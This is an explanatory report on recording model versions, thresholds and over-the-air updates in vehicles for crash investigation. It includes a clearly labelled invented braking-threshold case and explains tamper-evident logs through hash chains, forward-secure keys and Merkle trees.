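# Immutable audit logs and over-the-air update control for machine-learning models in vehicles

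## What changes in a driving model after sale, and why it is hard to trace

An over-the-air (OTA) update is a change to a vehicle's software, model or settings that the manufacturer delivers wirelessly. Carmakers use OTA updates to fix faults, close security holes and add features without calling the car into a workshop. In vehicles that drive themselves or help the driver steer and brake, the updates also change the machine-learning models that recognise pedestrians, predict what other traffic will do and choose a path. A car that crashes two years after its sale may therefore drive quite differently from the way it did when new. An audit log should let an investigator establish what changed, when, why and on whose authority. Engineers often call such a log "immutable", but in practice this means only that an inspector can detect later tampering.

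A modern car contains dozens of computers, called electronic control units (ECUs), each with its own software and its own job, from running the engine to moving the windows. For a long time, mechanics updated them at service centres with dedicated tools. Halder, Ghosal and Conti (2019), in *Secure OTA Software Updates in Connected Vehicles*, describe the wireless method that has partly replaced these visits, in which a communications unit in the car downloads a package from the manufacturer's server, verifies it and passes the contents to the right ECUs to install. Bhattacharjee and Shi (2025), in *Software Updates for Large-Scale Autonomous Vehicles Deployment*, estimate that a connected car has 80 to 100 million lines of code and that a fully self-driving prototype could exceed 250 to 300 million.

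### From retraining to activation

A new version of a driving model often begins with scenes that the old version handled badly. *AdaptAV* (Zhu, Ungrupulithaya and colleagues, 2026) describes a small research version of the whole process. An autonomous shuttle recorded about 14,000 camera frames at 15 per second, roughly a quarter of an hour of driving, and sent them to a cloud server as compressed video. There, a large, accurate model that was too slow to run in the shuttle labelled the objects in a sample of the frames. The server then retrained the shuttle's smaller model to match those labels, in four rounds. Nobody labelled the images by hand, so the small model could learn the large model's mistakes, and anyone tracing such a mistake would need to know which large model had done the labelling.

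Before a car can use the retrained model, a compiler must translate it for the vehicle's chip, choosing a fast routine for each layer of the network. The output is the model artefact, the file that a particular vehicle computer runs. The chipmaker NVIDIA supplies a compiler, TensorRT, for its own processors. In *How TensorRT Works*, NVIDIA tells developers to treat the compiled file as a program, because loading one from an untrusted source amounts to running untrusted code.

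Compiling a trained model makes it harder to trace, because the compiler chooses routines by timing them, and the timings vary with whatever else the chip is doing. NVIDIA's *How TensorRT Works*, in its edition for in-vehicle computers, warns that two builds of the same model may therefore contain different routines, which perform the arithmetic in a different order and give slightly different outputs. The effect is usually very small, but it can grow when the compiler is allowed to choose between number formats of different precision. Once built, a file gives the same output for the same input in the same environment, with a few exceptions. By default, NVIDIA guarantees the file only for the operating system, processor type, chip model and compiler version used in the build. A fleet with two generations of computer may therefore need two artefacts from one retrained model, and each needs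 its own entry in any record.

Bhattacharjee and Shi describe the testing that follows. Engineers replay recorded sensor data through the new software, run it in simulated traffic, and then run it in "shadow mode", where it processes live data on real vehicles without controlling them. *Determining Absence of Unreasonable Risk* (Favarò, Schnelle and colleagues, 2025) describes how the robotaxi operator Waymo then decides whether to release software. Waymo judges a release against twelve criteria, including cybersecurity, compliance with traffic rules and predicted collision rates compared with those of human drivers. The owner of each assessment method writes a report, a steering committee of senior leaders drafts a recommendation, and a Safety Board makes the decision. The Board approves a specified configuration of hardware and software for a specified use, and sets the mileage, locations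 and pace of the rollout. The paper omits the numerical targets, so outsiders cannot use it to check whether a given release deserved approval.

Before the approved files leave the company, it has to protect them against substitution on the way to the car. Two basic tools do most of this work:

- A hash is a short fingerprint computed from a file. Anyone with the same file can repeat the calculation and get the same fingerprint, and in practice a change to any bit of the file produces a different one.
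- A digital signature is a value that only the holder of a secret key can produce and that anyone with the matching public key can check. Manufacturers commonly sign the hash of a file, or a list of such hashes, rather than the whole file.

If the hash matches and the signature is valid, the car has received exactly the file that the key holder signed. The check doesn't prove that the model is safe or that the key holder had permission to sign it. A thief with the secret key can produce valid signatures, so Uptane, an open standard for vehicle updates, divides authority among several keys.

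The car then downloads the package, often as a list of differences from the old version to reduce the download size. Bhattacharjee and Shi describe a common arrangement in which the vehicle has two storage areas. The car runs the old software from one while it writes the new software to the other. It switches to the new copy once that copy has passed its checks and the car is parked with enough charge. If something fails, the car switches back.

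Installing an update does not necessarily change how the car drives. Manufacturers can use feature flags to turn installed software on or off, and Bhattacharjee and Shi recommend turning on a large driving model gradually, by city, weather or time of day. Two cars with identical files can therefore behave differently at the same time. The time of activation matters more to an investigator than the time of download, but a log that ends at installation does not record it.

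### Why a trained model is harder to trace than ordinary code

When a programmer changes ordinary code, a reviewer can compare the old and new versions and find the altered line. If that line made the car brake at 20 metres and now makes it brake at 15, the reviewer can largely understand the change by reading it.

Comparing two versions of a trained model's file does not show how its behaviour has changed. The small model that Zhu and colleagues used on their shuttle has 3,206,976 parameters, the numbers that training adjusts, in a file of about 28 megabytes. One round of retraining can alter all of them, leaving about three million small differences, none of which can be read as "brake later for cyclists". Together, though, these differences can change behaviour drastically. When Zhu and colleagues tested the model on road videos unlike those it had learned from, it scored 0.6 per cent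 at detecting cars, on a measure that counts both missed objects and false alarms. Retraining raised the score to nearly 60 per cent without changing the network's design. Any explanation of such a change has to come from outside the file, from the training images, the labels and the tests, and it will usually describe a tendency rather than account for a single decision at a particular junction.

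Threshold changes cause the opposite difficulty because they are tiny and easy to miss. A threshold is a cutoff used to turn a model's score into a decision. Suppose a model gives a score of 0.62 to the possibility that a shape ahead is a pedestrian. The car brakes if the threshold is 0.60 but not if it is 0.65. If the manufacturer keeps thresholds in a separate settings file, changing one leaves the model's hash the same, and the version number on the owner's screen may not change either.

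A collision in Phoenix on 21 May 2024 shows how much can hang on such a number. A Waymo car without passengers was pulling over at low speed in an alley when it struck a wooden utility pole. According to The Robot Report, Waymo's update corrected an error by which the software assigned "a low damage score" to the pole, and it also added the alley's hard road edge to the map. Waymo reported the fault to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US vehicle safety regulator. The filing, NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 24E-049* (2024), lists the software and the map as separate components, with a software release on 29 May and a map update on 4 June. In the days between, a car could have had the new software and the old map, and a software version number alone would not have revealed it. (The change does not seem to have been wireless: The Drive (2024) reported that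 engineers made it at Waymo's shop. The problem of identifying the combination is the same either way.)

Calibration adds another set of numbers, and a record that reads only "calibration updated" is ambiguous because the word has two meanings. Sensor calibration gives the software the position and direction of each camera or radar, so a small error can shift the apparent position of every object the car detects. Model calibration is a step in compressing a network, in which engineers measure the range of values inside it so that the compiler can round them to a coarser, faster format. NVIDIA tells developers to build new model calibration tables whenever they move to a new version of its compiler.

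Owners can also change which parts of the software are active. In December 2023 Tesla recalled all its models equipped with Autopilot, its driver-assistance system, because the controls might not do enough to prevent misuse by drivers. The following April, NHTSA (2024) opened a query into whether the remedy was adequate. According to the notice, quoted in Electrek (2024), Tesla stated that owners had to opt in to part of the remedy and that drivers could easily reverse that part. Two crashed cars could therefore both have received the recall update even though only one had the whole remedy switched on when it crashed.

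Bhattacharjee and Shi propose tying code, maps, calibrations, models and driving policies to a single release that the car installs as one transaction. They want this for safety, because mismatched parts can fail in combination, but it would also let an investigator identify the whole set from one label. The label would not reflect later changes to flags or owner settings.

### What the vehicle did, what it was running, and who changed it

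After a car crash, an investigator needs at least three different records, and different systems usually hold them.

Crash recorders and driving logs capture the vehicle's speed and braking, whether the automation was engaged, and perhaps what the cameras saw. They may show that the car never braked for a pedestrian, but not which model failed to detect the pedestrian or which threshold applied.

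The configuration record lists every software, model, threshold, map and calibration version active in the vehicle at that moment. The manufacturer often has the best copy. When Waymo recalled vehicles in July 2026 because they might enter freeway construction zones and drive through them at speed, it identified the affected ones from its own information about the software on each vehicle. It could do this because it owns all of them, according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026). This makes recalls efficient, but it also means that an outside investigator depends on the company under investigation to learn what a vehicle was running, unless the car keeps its own copy or the company's log would show any later edits.

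To learn who changed the software and why, an investigator needs the company's records of its decisions, including the fault report that prompted the retraining, the test results, the names of those who approved the release, and the order to activate it. Hardly any of this needs to be stored in the car. Without these records, the investigator may be able to prove that a new model was active but still not know whether anyone had tested it on the situation that led to the crash.

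The three records are of little use separately, and combining them requires a trustworthy clock and a reliable vehicle identity. Suppose the manufacturer's server logs a new model's activation at 14:01 and the car's recorder puts the crash at 14:03. If the car's clock runs five minutes fast, the crash happened at 13:58, when the old model was still driving. Similarly, if a workshop moves a computer from one car to another, a log that identifies only the computer will attach one car's history to the other.

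### Approval before sale and recall after it

Whether any authority learns of a change depends heavily on where the car is sold. Europe, Japan and several other jurisdictions use type approval. Under the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2018/858* (2018), a public authority certifies that a type of vehicle meets the requirements before the manufacturer can sell it, and the authority may access the vehicle's software and algorithms as it considers necessary. The authority keeps a file on the approval, with a chronological index of changes, for ten years after the approval ends. The manufacturer must report any change to the particulars in that file without delay, and the authority decides whether to amend the approval or require a new one. This duty covers only what the file describes, so if the file describes a braking function in general terms, retraining the model behind that function might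 not change any recorded particular. UN Regulation No. 156 deals with software updates more directly.

The United States has no type approval for vehicles. Manufacturers certify that their own vehicles meet federal safety standards and must use reasonable care in doing so, according to NHTSA's *New Manufacturers Handbook* (2025). NHTSA's *Recommended Best Practices for Importers of Motor Vehicles and Motor Vehicle Equipment* (2016) argues that this arrangement reduces costs, avoids lengthy government testing and brings new safety technology to market sooner. Most control comes after certification. A manufacturer that determines that a vehicle has a safety defect must notify NHTSA within five working days, inform owners and provide a remedy, usually free of charge. NHTSA can also order a recall itself.

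The public record of software changes in the United States mainly covers admitted or alleged defects, and it can appear after the change. Waymo had repaired all 672 vehicles in the utility pole recall by 6 June 2024, while NHTSA (2024) dates the company's report to 10 June. Other changes may never appear as recalls. The notice on Tesla's Autopilot mentions further updates, sent outside the recall, that seemed to address related problems. Type approval lets an authority examine changes earlier, but a reviewer learns much less from a description of a model than from testing it.

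Several kinds of evidence bear on whether better records are feasible. Design and security analysis can establish what a log or a signature would prove if the assumptions hold in a real car. Written rules set out what manufacturers must record and disclose, though manufacturers do not always comply. Researchers who attack update systems or build prototypes find weaknesses that are not apparent from a design on paper, but they often work on a test bench or a single vehicle. Recalls and failed updates involve fleets in everyday use, but the account usually comes from the manufacturer. Crash investigations and court cases come closest to the purpose of an audit log, because someone has to use whatever records survive to reconstruct what a particular car was running.

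## What a record of model versions, thresholds and updates has to contain

An investigator usually starts with a vehicle and a crash time, and has to trace the decision behind the car's behavior, which somebody may have made months earlier. A single list of updates is poorly suited to this because a release applies to every car that receives it, a configuration belongs to one car, and an activation happens at one moment. A workable record keeps separate entries for each and links them. The company writes a release entry whenever it approves something that can change how its cars drive. A configuration manifest lists everything active on one vehicle at one time, and the vehicle's event entries record each change of configuration. None of the standards and proposals described below provides all of this.

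### The release entry

Release entries should cover thresholds, maps and calibrations as well as models. For a trained model, the entry needs these fields:

| Field | What the company records | What an investigator can do with it |
|---|---|---|
| Identifier and hash | A name it has never used before, and the hash of the exact file sent to cars | Match the file in a crashed car to this entry |
| Training data | Versions of the images and labels, and the source of the labels | Check whether the data lacked a kind of scene |
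| Code and starting model | Versions of the training code, and the model from which retraining began | Follow a fault back to an earlier model |
| Build | Compiler version, compiler settings and target chip | Tell apart files made from the same model |
| Tests | Test data, pass marks and results for each type of situation | See whether anyone tested the situation in the crash |
| Approver | The person or board, the time and a digital signature | Find out whom to question |
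| Reason | The purpose of the change, with links to fault reports | Compare the purpose with the effect |
| Version replaced | The identifier of the previous release | Find what the car ran before |

The training fields are useful only if they are linked to one another. *Assessing High-Risk AI Systems under the EU AI Act* (2025) uses the example of a detector for attacks on a car's internal network. The detector's developer would keep links from the raw network recordings, through the scripts that prepare them and the training datasets, to each trained version and each deployed file. It would also set retention periods for logs, datasets and models. If a company deletes a person's images at that person's request, the dataset no longer matches its recorded hash, and the entry needs a note explaining the mismatch.

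The code that prepares the model's input should have its own version number. It might crop or brighten each camera image, so changing it can alter the model's output while the model's hash stays the same. Bhattacharjee and Shi would put this code in the same signed package as the model.

The test field needs to contain more than "passed". *Pay Only for Disagreement* (2026) proposes a fuller record for tests of whether an updated model performs worse than its predecessor. The record holds the largest decline the developer will tolerate, the required confidence, the verdict, the number of human labels used and a table of results for separate slices of the test data. A third party can recompute the verdict from the logged steps. For a vehicle model, the slices might be night, rain and cyclists. A model that improves on average can still get worse at night, which an overall score would not show.

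Where one model has several artefacts for different chips, each artefact's entry should link back to the model's own entry. *Scalable GPU-Based Integrity Verification for Large Machine Learning Models* (2025) arranges versions this way, in a family tree whose links are steps such as further training or rounding the model's numbers to a coarser format. Suppose a crashed car has an artefact for an older chip. If the fault came from the rounding, only cars with that artefact have it, but if it came from the training images, every artefact descended from the same model may have it, and the tree identifies those artefacts.

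A company must also never reuse an identifier. If it withdraws settings release 7.2 after 40 cars have installed it, then issues a corrected file under the same name, every later entry that reads "7.2" could refer to either file.

The opposite problem, one file with two names, arises even when everyone follows the rules. AUTOSAR, a partnership of carmakers and suppliers, publishes common specifications for vehicle software. Its *Specification of Update and Configuration Management* (November 2025 release) requires the car's update manager to reject any package whose version number is not higher than the installed one. An engineer who wants to bring back an old version must therefore repackage it under a higher number. Version 9 may then contain the same software as version 7, and someone reading only the version numbers would think it was new. A hash computed from the contents alone, without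 the version label, shows that the two match.

### The configuration manifest

The manifest is a signed list for one vehicle. It should include the vehicle's identity, the serial number of each ECU, and a hash for every piece of software, model artefact, threshold file, map and calibration in use. It should also include the state of each feature flag, any owner settings that affect driving, the time the list took effect and the identifier of the previous manifest.

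Some update systems already make part of this list before they send anything. *Towards a Formal Verification of Secure Vehicle Software Updates* (2025) describes one, UniSUF, which builds a package for a single vehicle from a list of the software files and configurations meant for that vehicle. Falco and Siegel (2020), in *Assuring Automotive Data and Software Integrity Employing Distributed Hash Tables and Blockchain*, explain how the software in a car can come to differ from what it should have. Factories record the versions they install, but some workshops use tools that never contact the manufacturer, hobbyists reprogram their own cars, and owners fit used modules from scrapped vehicles. Some reprogramming methods rewrite a module's memory without registering a software change, so the module still reports its old version.

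Falco and Siegel propose that every module regularly produce a hash of its software version, the date and the time. This would catch many inconsistencies, but if the module takes the version from its own label and the label is wrong, the hash will be valid but based on the wrong version. A manifest should therefore use hashes of the files themselves.

*Security and Resilience in Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) describes a test vehicle whose computer periodically hashes the weights of its object-detection model together with the configuration files, including the detection thresholds, and compares the result with a trusted value. A changed threshold produces a mismatch even if the weights are the same. But the combined hash does not identify which file changed, so a manifest needs a hash for each file as well as one for the whole list. Uptane's signed version reports could supply some of these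 entries.

The hash of the whole list could also be useful outside the company. *Data-Driven Analysis of Crash Patterns in SAE Level 2 and Level 4* (2025) uses 2,703 US crash records with 137 data elements, including the version of the driving system. Recording the hash in that field would distinguish two cars with different thresholds, which an ordinary version number may not do.

### Vehicle events, and why "installed" is not "running"

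The car should write an entry when the server offers a release, when the download finishes, when the hash and signature checks pass, when installation ends and when the new version starts to run. It should also log failures, rollbacks and any change to a threshold or feature flag, however the change reached the car. Each entry needs the time, the clock's status, the vehicle and ECU, the release identifier, the result, and the person or system that gave the command. When the active configuration changes, the entry should also name the old and new manifests.

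AUTOSAR's specification already separates many of these steps, with distinct states for software that the car has transferred, processed, begun to activate, begun to verify, activated or rolled back. Once an update is complete, the software's state becomes "present", but AUTOSAR notes that this does not show whether the software is running.

A pending restart or feature flag can delay the switch from installing a model to running it by hours or weeks, and the running model can also change without an update. When the test vehicle in *Security and Resilience in Autonomous Vehicles* finds a hash mismatch, it logs the anomaly and switches to a backup perception module without restarting, then switches back once the hashes match again. In the meantime, the car's decisions depend on the backup, regardless of what the list of installed software contains. The most reliable "running" entry would come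 from the program that loads the model and would include the hash of the file it had just loaded.

AUTOSAR's update history is a useful start, but it lacks details an investigation would need. Each entry has six fields: time, software name, version, action, result and error code. It does not include a hash, an approver or a reason. The update manager cannot identify the programs that send it commands, so it could not record who sent them without help. AUTOSAR also recommends that the car delete update packages, logs and older software versions after an update to save space, so the company has to keep its own copies.

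AUTOSAR's update manager cannot change a parameter separately, so even one new threshold requires a full package and a new version number. This is cumbersome, but it helps an investigator as long as nobody changes the software by another route, which AUTOSAR warns would make the version information inconsistent.

A car should also be able to report why an update failed. Moran and Birkholz (2026), in *Secure Reporting of SUIT Update Status*, specify a compact report for small connected devices. A developer who has the original update instructions can use the report to reconstruct the decisions the device made while following them. The steering group of the Internet Engineering Task Force, a standards body, announced its approval of the format in IESG's *Protocol Action* (2025), but a missing reference was holding up publication in May 2026, according to the public history in IETF's *Secure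 Reporting of SUIT Update Status* (2026).

### An invented example: from 0.55 to 0.65

The following case is invented, including every name and number in it. A car strikes a pedestrian who is standing in an unlit road at 18:42 on 12 November. The owner's screen shows firmware 4.8.1, as it did a month earlier. The company and the car hold these entries:

| Time | Source | Entry |
|---|---|---|
| 30 October, 15:20 | Company | Release S-317 sets the pedestrian braking threshold to 0.65. It replaces S-291 (0.55) and works with model P-88. Reason: "reduce false braking near roadside posters". Tests: one third fewer false stops, no overall change in missed pedestrians. Approver: braking release manager. |
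| 3 November, 01:10 | Car | Server offers S-317 as a settings push |
| 3 November, 01:11 | Car | Download ends; hash and signature match |
| 3 November, 01:12 | Car | Installation ends; S-317 waits for a restart |
| 3 November, 07:32 | Car | Braking software loads S-317; manifest M-112 replaces M-111 |
| 12 November, 18:42 | Crash recorder | Collision |

The investigator can now work backwards with four queries.

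1. *Which manifest was active at the time of the crash, after correcting for any clock error?* M-112, which took effect on 3 November at 07:32. The car has no later manifest.
2. *How does M-112 differ from M-111?* The firmware, model, map and calibration have the same hashes in both. Only the threshold file differs, with S-317 in place of S-291.
3. *Who approved S-317, and why?* The release entry names the braking release manager and gives the reason about posters. It contains no separate test result for pedestrians at night.
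4. *What would the car have done under the old setting?* The investigator runs the recorded camera images through model P-88 and compares its scores with each threshold.

The replay gives these results:

| Distance to pedestrian | Model's score | Threshold 0.55 | Threshold 0.65 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 24 metres | 0.41 | No braking | No braking |
| 18 metres | 0.58 | Braking starts | No braking |
| 12 metres | 0.61 | Already braking | No braking |
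| 6 metres | 0.68 | Already braking | Braking starts |

The car was travelling at 40 km/h, or about 11.1 metres per second. If the brakes act at once and slow it by 8 metres per second every second, its stopping distance is the square of its speed divided by twice the deceleration, 11.1² ÷ (2 × 8), or about 7.7 metres. Under the old threshold it would have stopped with roughly 10 metres to spare. Under the new one it had 6 metres left, and it hit the pedestrian at about 19 km/h. An investigator could not have worked out the effect of the new threshold from the firmware number.

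*ROCAS* (Feng, Ye and colleagues, 2024) applied a similar logic to an open-source driving system, LAV, that stopped abruptly in a simulated roundabout. LAV brakes when one of its models outputs a probability above 0.1 that it should brake. A red truck ahead looked enough like a red traffic light to raise that probability to around 0.2. The car did not stop when the researchers removed the truck, or when they kept the truck and raised the threshold to 0.5. Changing the maximum speed made no difference.

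LAV's error was the reverse of the one in the invented case, and it shows why a competent engineer might raise a braking threshold. A sudden stop in a roundabout can cause a rear-end collision. The higher threshold prevents some of these stops, but it also makes the car brake later, or not at all, when the model is unsure about a real hazard.

Feng and colleagues sorted 144 simulated accidents into 12 types and found a responsible setting for ten of them. In the other two, the software lacked a feature it needed, such as a way to avoid a collision from the side, so no setting could have helped. Large driving systems have so many settings that the search was hard. Baidu's Apollo has 1,114, and a brute-force search found nothing in 12 hours. The researchers compared the messages between modules in a crash and in a safe run of the same scene, then looked only at the module where the two runs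 first diverged. This removed an average of 85.8 per cent of the settings from the search.

A good change log could have immediately narrowed the search to one setting, as it does in the invented case. But a log only shows what changed. If LAV's threshold of 0.1 had been there since the system's first day, comparing manifests would have found nothing, so an investigator may need both methods.

### Where the trail can fail

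The reason field contains only what somebody chose to write at the time. "Reduce false braking near roadside posters" might be true but omit many customer complaints, or a deadline that ruled out tests at night. The approver's signature shows that they signed the explanation, but not that it was complete. Links to the original fault reports, test logs and any objections from engineers would help an investigator check the explanation.

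The collision came nine days after the update, but this timing does not prove that the update caused it, because the camera may also have become dirty or the evenings darker during those days. If the pedestrian had stepped out 5 metres ahead of the car, the car could not have stopped under either threshold, and the update would have had little to do with the collision. Bhattacharjee and Shi recommend comparing safety measures between updated and non-updated vehicles, which can reveal an effect that one crash cannot. However, serious collisions are rare, so a small fleet may not have enough of them for a clear answer. Even a convincing replay would not show whether a threshold of 0.65 was unreasonable, because that depends partly on the collisions prevented by having fewer false stops.

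Replay also needs the original inputs, which are bulky. Zhu and colleagues calculate that one full high-definition camera recording 30 frames a second produces about 1.4 gigabits every second. Half a minute comes to more than 5 gigabytes, and a self-driving car has several cameras. Their video compression reduced one dataset from 286 gigabytes to 4.2 gigabytes. Ordinary video compression discards detail, so the model may score the stored image slightly differently from the live one. With a threshold of 0.65, that difference is unlikely to change the result for a score of 0.58, but it could for a score of 0.64.

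A threshold change can be investigated with less data if the car logs the model's scores and the threshold in force while driving. The investigator could then compare thresholds of 0.55 and 0.65 without running the model at all. Logs of this kind are fairly small. The messages between modules that Feng and colleagues recorded took up about 30 megabytes for 30 seconds. Stored scores don't show how a different model would have interpreted the scene, so investigating a change of model still requires the images.

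Rerunning the computation may not give the same result either. *Trustworthy Data- and ML-Ops for Intelligent Transportation Systems and Logistics* (2026) warns that the same training data may produce different models and the same test data different outputs. A company that keeps only the data and instructions for training a model may therefore be unable to recreate it. Given NVIDIA's warning about its compiler, even recompiling the right model may not be enough, so the company should keep the compiled file itself and a matching computer to run it on. Before trying the old threshold, the investigator should check that a replay under the new one reproduces what the car actually did, because otherwise comparing the two is worth little.

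Even when everything repeats perfectly, replay can establish only the first decision that differs, because the recorded images show the road as the car actually travelled along it. Once the replayed software brakes at 18 metres, a real car would have slowed down, and its next images would have been different. Working out what would have happened after that requires a calculation like the one above or a simulation.

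Feng and colleagues worked entirely in simulation, partly because companies usually treat data from real accidents as proprietary. Their method can find the setting responsible for an accident only if the driving system has separate modules. If a single network turns camera images directly into driving commands, the method can find only the object that triggered the accident. A person must still study how the software uses a suspect setting before explaining the crash.

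### Models that keep learning

The entries described so far are designed for a model that stays the same between releases. If the model adapts while the car is in use, its hash soon stops matching any release. *Governable Individuals* (Qin, Luan and colleagues, 2026) describes the same problem in robots and proposes identifying a robot by a signed statement of what it may do, who may update it and how others can audit it, rather than by a hash of its weights. Learning within those limits would add an entry to a signed audit trail and leave the statement unchanged. Widening the limits would require the operator's signature.

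The proposal would help establish whether a machine had permission to take an action. It would help less in explaining why a car missed a pedestrian, because two cars with the same signed statement could have learned to brake differently. Qin and colleagues have built software that implements the proposal, and they disclose their stake in it. They also accept that the limits hold only if a checking program correctly judges the effects of each action.

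An investigator would still need the model as it was at the moment of the crash. After each round of learning, the car could log the model's new hash, the previous hash and the period of driving that supplied the data. It could also save a copy of the model whenever the crash recorder triggers. A copy of a model as small as the one on Zhu and colleagues' shuttle would take up little space.

In federated learning, a coordinator sends a shared model to many cars. Each car trains it on its own data and returns only the changes to the model, which the coordinator averages into a new version. The release entry for each new version would have to list the cars that took part, the hash of each car's changes, the weight those changes received in the average, and the averaging code.

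Several proposals cover parts of this record. *Federated Learning on the American Science Cloud using APPFL* (2026), written for scientific computing, proposes saving the shared model after every training round and linking it to the participants. It leaves open whether to store whole models, differences between them or compressed updates. In *Nautilus* (2026), a roadside unit coordinates the cars and commits to a hash of its training plan before each round, so that an auditor can later check whether the round followed the plan. *Zero-Trust Federated Learning for Connected Aftermarket Devices* (Puppala, 2026) argues that such a system needs to record which model, policy, device condition and update evidence influenced each action. Puppala tested the design only on synthetic data.

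Storage is a serious constraint. *AuditFL* (Balla and Lalis, 2026) puts short identifiers for every contribution and every shared model on a blockchain, a ledger that many parties hold in common, and keeps the files elsewhere. With 200 participants and 12 rounds, the system made 5,026 ledger transactions and stored 2,413 files totalling 144.9 mebibytes. The files were small because the task was to recognise handwritten digits. The same number of files the size of the shuttle's 28-megabyte model would fill about 67 gigabytes, and a carmaker might have a million participants.

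Even a complete list of contributions does not show which one caused a fault. *Initiating Removal from Operational Symptoms in Federated Vehicular Networks* (Ding, Huang and Duan, 2026) describes a car in fog that mislabels what it sees and contributes the error to the shared model. Many rounds later, a different car has a near miss. Its report does not identify the first car or the round, and by then the error has spread to every car that has downloaded the model since.

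Their method tries to trace the near miss back to the contributions behind it. Cars report the current model's errors on their recent driving. The coordinator estimates how much of each past contribution survives in the model, and gives a high score to those whose surviving part points in the direction of the current errors. It weakens suspect contributions in every round. When a score passes a threshold, the coordinator sends a few cars a trial model without that contribution, and removes the contribution permanently if the reported error goes away. The trial also guards against a car that reports a false near miss to discredit another.

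On three driving datasets, the method left 43 to 61 per cent less harm than the best alternative in eight of nine settings, and performance stayed within 0.36 points of retraining from scratch. Ding and colleagues also tried it on small robot cars. Their proof that removal is exact relies on an idealised assumption about training, so an investigator should treat the score as a strong lead, not a finding of fact.

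To save space, the coordinator in this method stores no past models or contributions, yet it corrects the shared model in every round. The company therefore has to save the models and keep a separate log of the scores, corrections and trial results, or nobody could later recover what the cars were running in a given week. Cars outside the coordinator's range keep driving with older copies until they reconnect, so each car's manifest has to include the round its model came from.

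Some federated systems protect drivers' privacy with secure aggregation, which shows the coordinator the combined result but not any one car's contribution. Ding and colleagues' scoring needs a summary of each contribution, so it would not work with these systems without changes. A fleet operator that hides individual contributions loses some of its ability to trace a fault to the car that introduced it.

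## How a log is made so that tampering shows

The investigator in the hypothetical pedestrian case could rely on the record of the threshold change only if nobody had edited it after the crash. The company would have a motive to soften its stated reason for the change, or to add night-time tests that it never ran. Someone who had secretly reprogrammed the car might want to delete the evidence. Cryptography can expose such edits, as long as someone the forger doesn't control has something to check the log against.

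### Hash chains and signatures

The simplest tamper-evident log is a hash chain. Each entry gets a hash that depends on its own content and on the hash of the entry before it:

h_i = H(h_(i−1) ‖ entry_i)

H is the hash function, and ‖ joins two pieces of data end to end. The chain starts from an agreed value, such as a row of zeros. A change to entry 3 alters h_3, which alters h_4, and so on to the end, so the newest hash depends on every entry in the log. Anyone who recorded the newest hash last week can recompute the chain up to that entry and check whether the result matches.

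If someone changes entry 3 and leaves the later hashes alone, the chain is no longer consistent. An insider who holds the whole chain can recompute those hashes, because the hash function is public and needs no secret. In a log of one million entries, this means recomputing 999,998 hashes, which takes an ordinary computer about a second. The new chain is as consistent as the old one, so the only way to detect the forgery is to compare the chain with a hash that someone else saved before the change.

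The company can also sign the newest hash each time it adds an entry. An outsider without the secret key then cannot pass off a rewritten chain as the company's, but an insider with the key can sign a rewritten chain. Even so, if a regulator holds a signed hash from October and the company produces a log in December that doesn't match it, the company can't claim that the regulator made up the hash.

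### Keys that the car erases after use

A log kept in the car is also vulnerable because its key has to be there too. Anyone who takes over the car's computer gets the key and can forge the whole history. *Cryptographic Support for Secure Logs on Untrusted Machines* (Schneier and Kelsey, 1998) proposes limiting the damage by changing the key after every entry and erasing the old one. Schneier and Kelsey had devices such as electronic wallets in mind, but the method suits a car that contacts a server only occasionally.

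The car and a trusted server begin with a shared secret key, A_0. To write entry number j, the car takes four steps:

1. It encrypts the entry with a one-time key, which it derives from A_j and the type of entry.
2. It extends a hash chain to cover the encrypted entry: Y_j = H(Y_(j−1), encrypted entry, type).
3. It computes a tag, Z_j = MAC(A_j, Y_j). A MAC, or message authentication code, is a value that only someone with the same secret key can compute or check.
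4. It replaces the key with A_(j+1) = H(A_j) and erases A_j.

If an attacker takes over the car after entry 500, the key in memory is A_501. Because nobody can run a hash function backwards, the attacker cannot recover A_500 or any earlier key, and so cannot make a valid tag for a changed version of entry 500. The server still has A_0, so it can recompute every key and check the whole log. However, an attacker who breaks in between steps 3 and 4 gets the key for the latest entry and can change that one entry.

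The encryption in step 1 lets the server disclose part of a log. It could give an investigator the keys to entries about software updates and withhold the keys to entries about where the car had been. The investigator could read the update entries but could not forge new ones, because the tags depend on a different key.

Schneier and Kelsey acknowledge that attackers who control the machine can make it log whatever they want. They can continue the log with plausible entries, or record a fake break-in hours after the real one. If they delete entries, the server can detect this only when the machine next contacts it.

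Who runs the server matters even more for crash investigations. Whoever holds A_0 can forge every entry in the log. If the manufacturer holds it, the method protects the record against thieves and careless workshops but not against the manufacturer. Yavuz, Ning and Reiter point out that outsiders cannot verify logs that depend on a shared secret. Public-key versions solve that problem but require much more computation. Alternatively, a regulator or an independent laboratory could hold A_0.

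### Merkle trees: short proofs from a long log

Checking a hash chain is slow. To confirm that one entry belongs to the chain behind the newest hash, an investigator needs data from every later entry as well. A Merkle tree shortens the work by hashing entries in pairs, then hashing the pairs in pairs, until one hash is left at the top, called the root. Crosby and Wallach, in *Efficient Data Structures for Tamper-Evident Logging*, adapted the tree in 2009 for logs that keep growing and whose operator nobody trusts. Laurie, Messeri and Stradling (2021), in *Certificate Transparency Version 2.0*, specify nearly the same tree for public logs of website certificates, the digital documents that tell a browser which key belongs to which site. The rules are:

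leaf = H(0 ‖ entry)

node = H(1 ‖ left ‖ right)

The 0 and the 1 prevent a forger from presenting a pair of hashes as if it were an entry.

Suppose a log has four entries with the leaf values 21, 58, 34 and 76. A toy hash combines two values by multiplying the left one by 10 and the right one by 3, adding the results, and taking the remainder after dividing by 97. Somebody then alters entry 2, which changes its leaf value from 58 to 12.

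| Part of the tree | Original | After the change to entry 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Leaf 1 | 21 | 21 |
| Leaf 2 | 58 | 12 |
| Leaf 3 | 34 | 34 |
| Leaf 4 | 76 | 76 |
| Leaves 1 and 2 combined | 93 | 52 |
| Leaves 3 and 4 combined | 83 | 83 |
| Root | 15 | 90 |

An investigator who holds the original root, 15, can check entry 2 without seeing the other three entries. The company supplies the entry and two numbers, 21 and 83. The investigator hashes the entry to get 58, combines 21 with 58 to get 93, and combines 93 with 83 to get 15. The altered entry would give 90. These supplementary numbers are called an inclusion proof. (A forger could easily beat the toy hash, which has only 97 possible values. A common real hash is 32 bytes long and has 2^256.)

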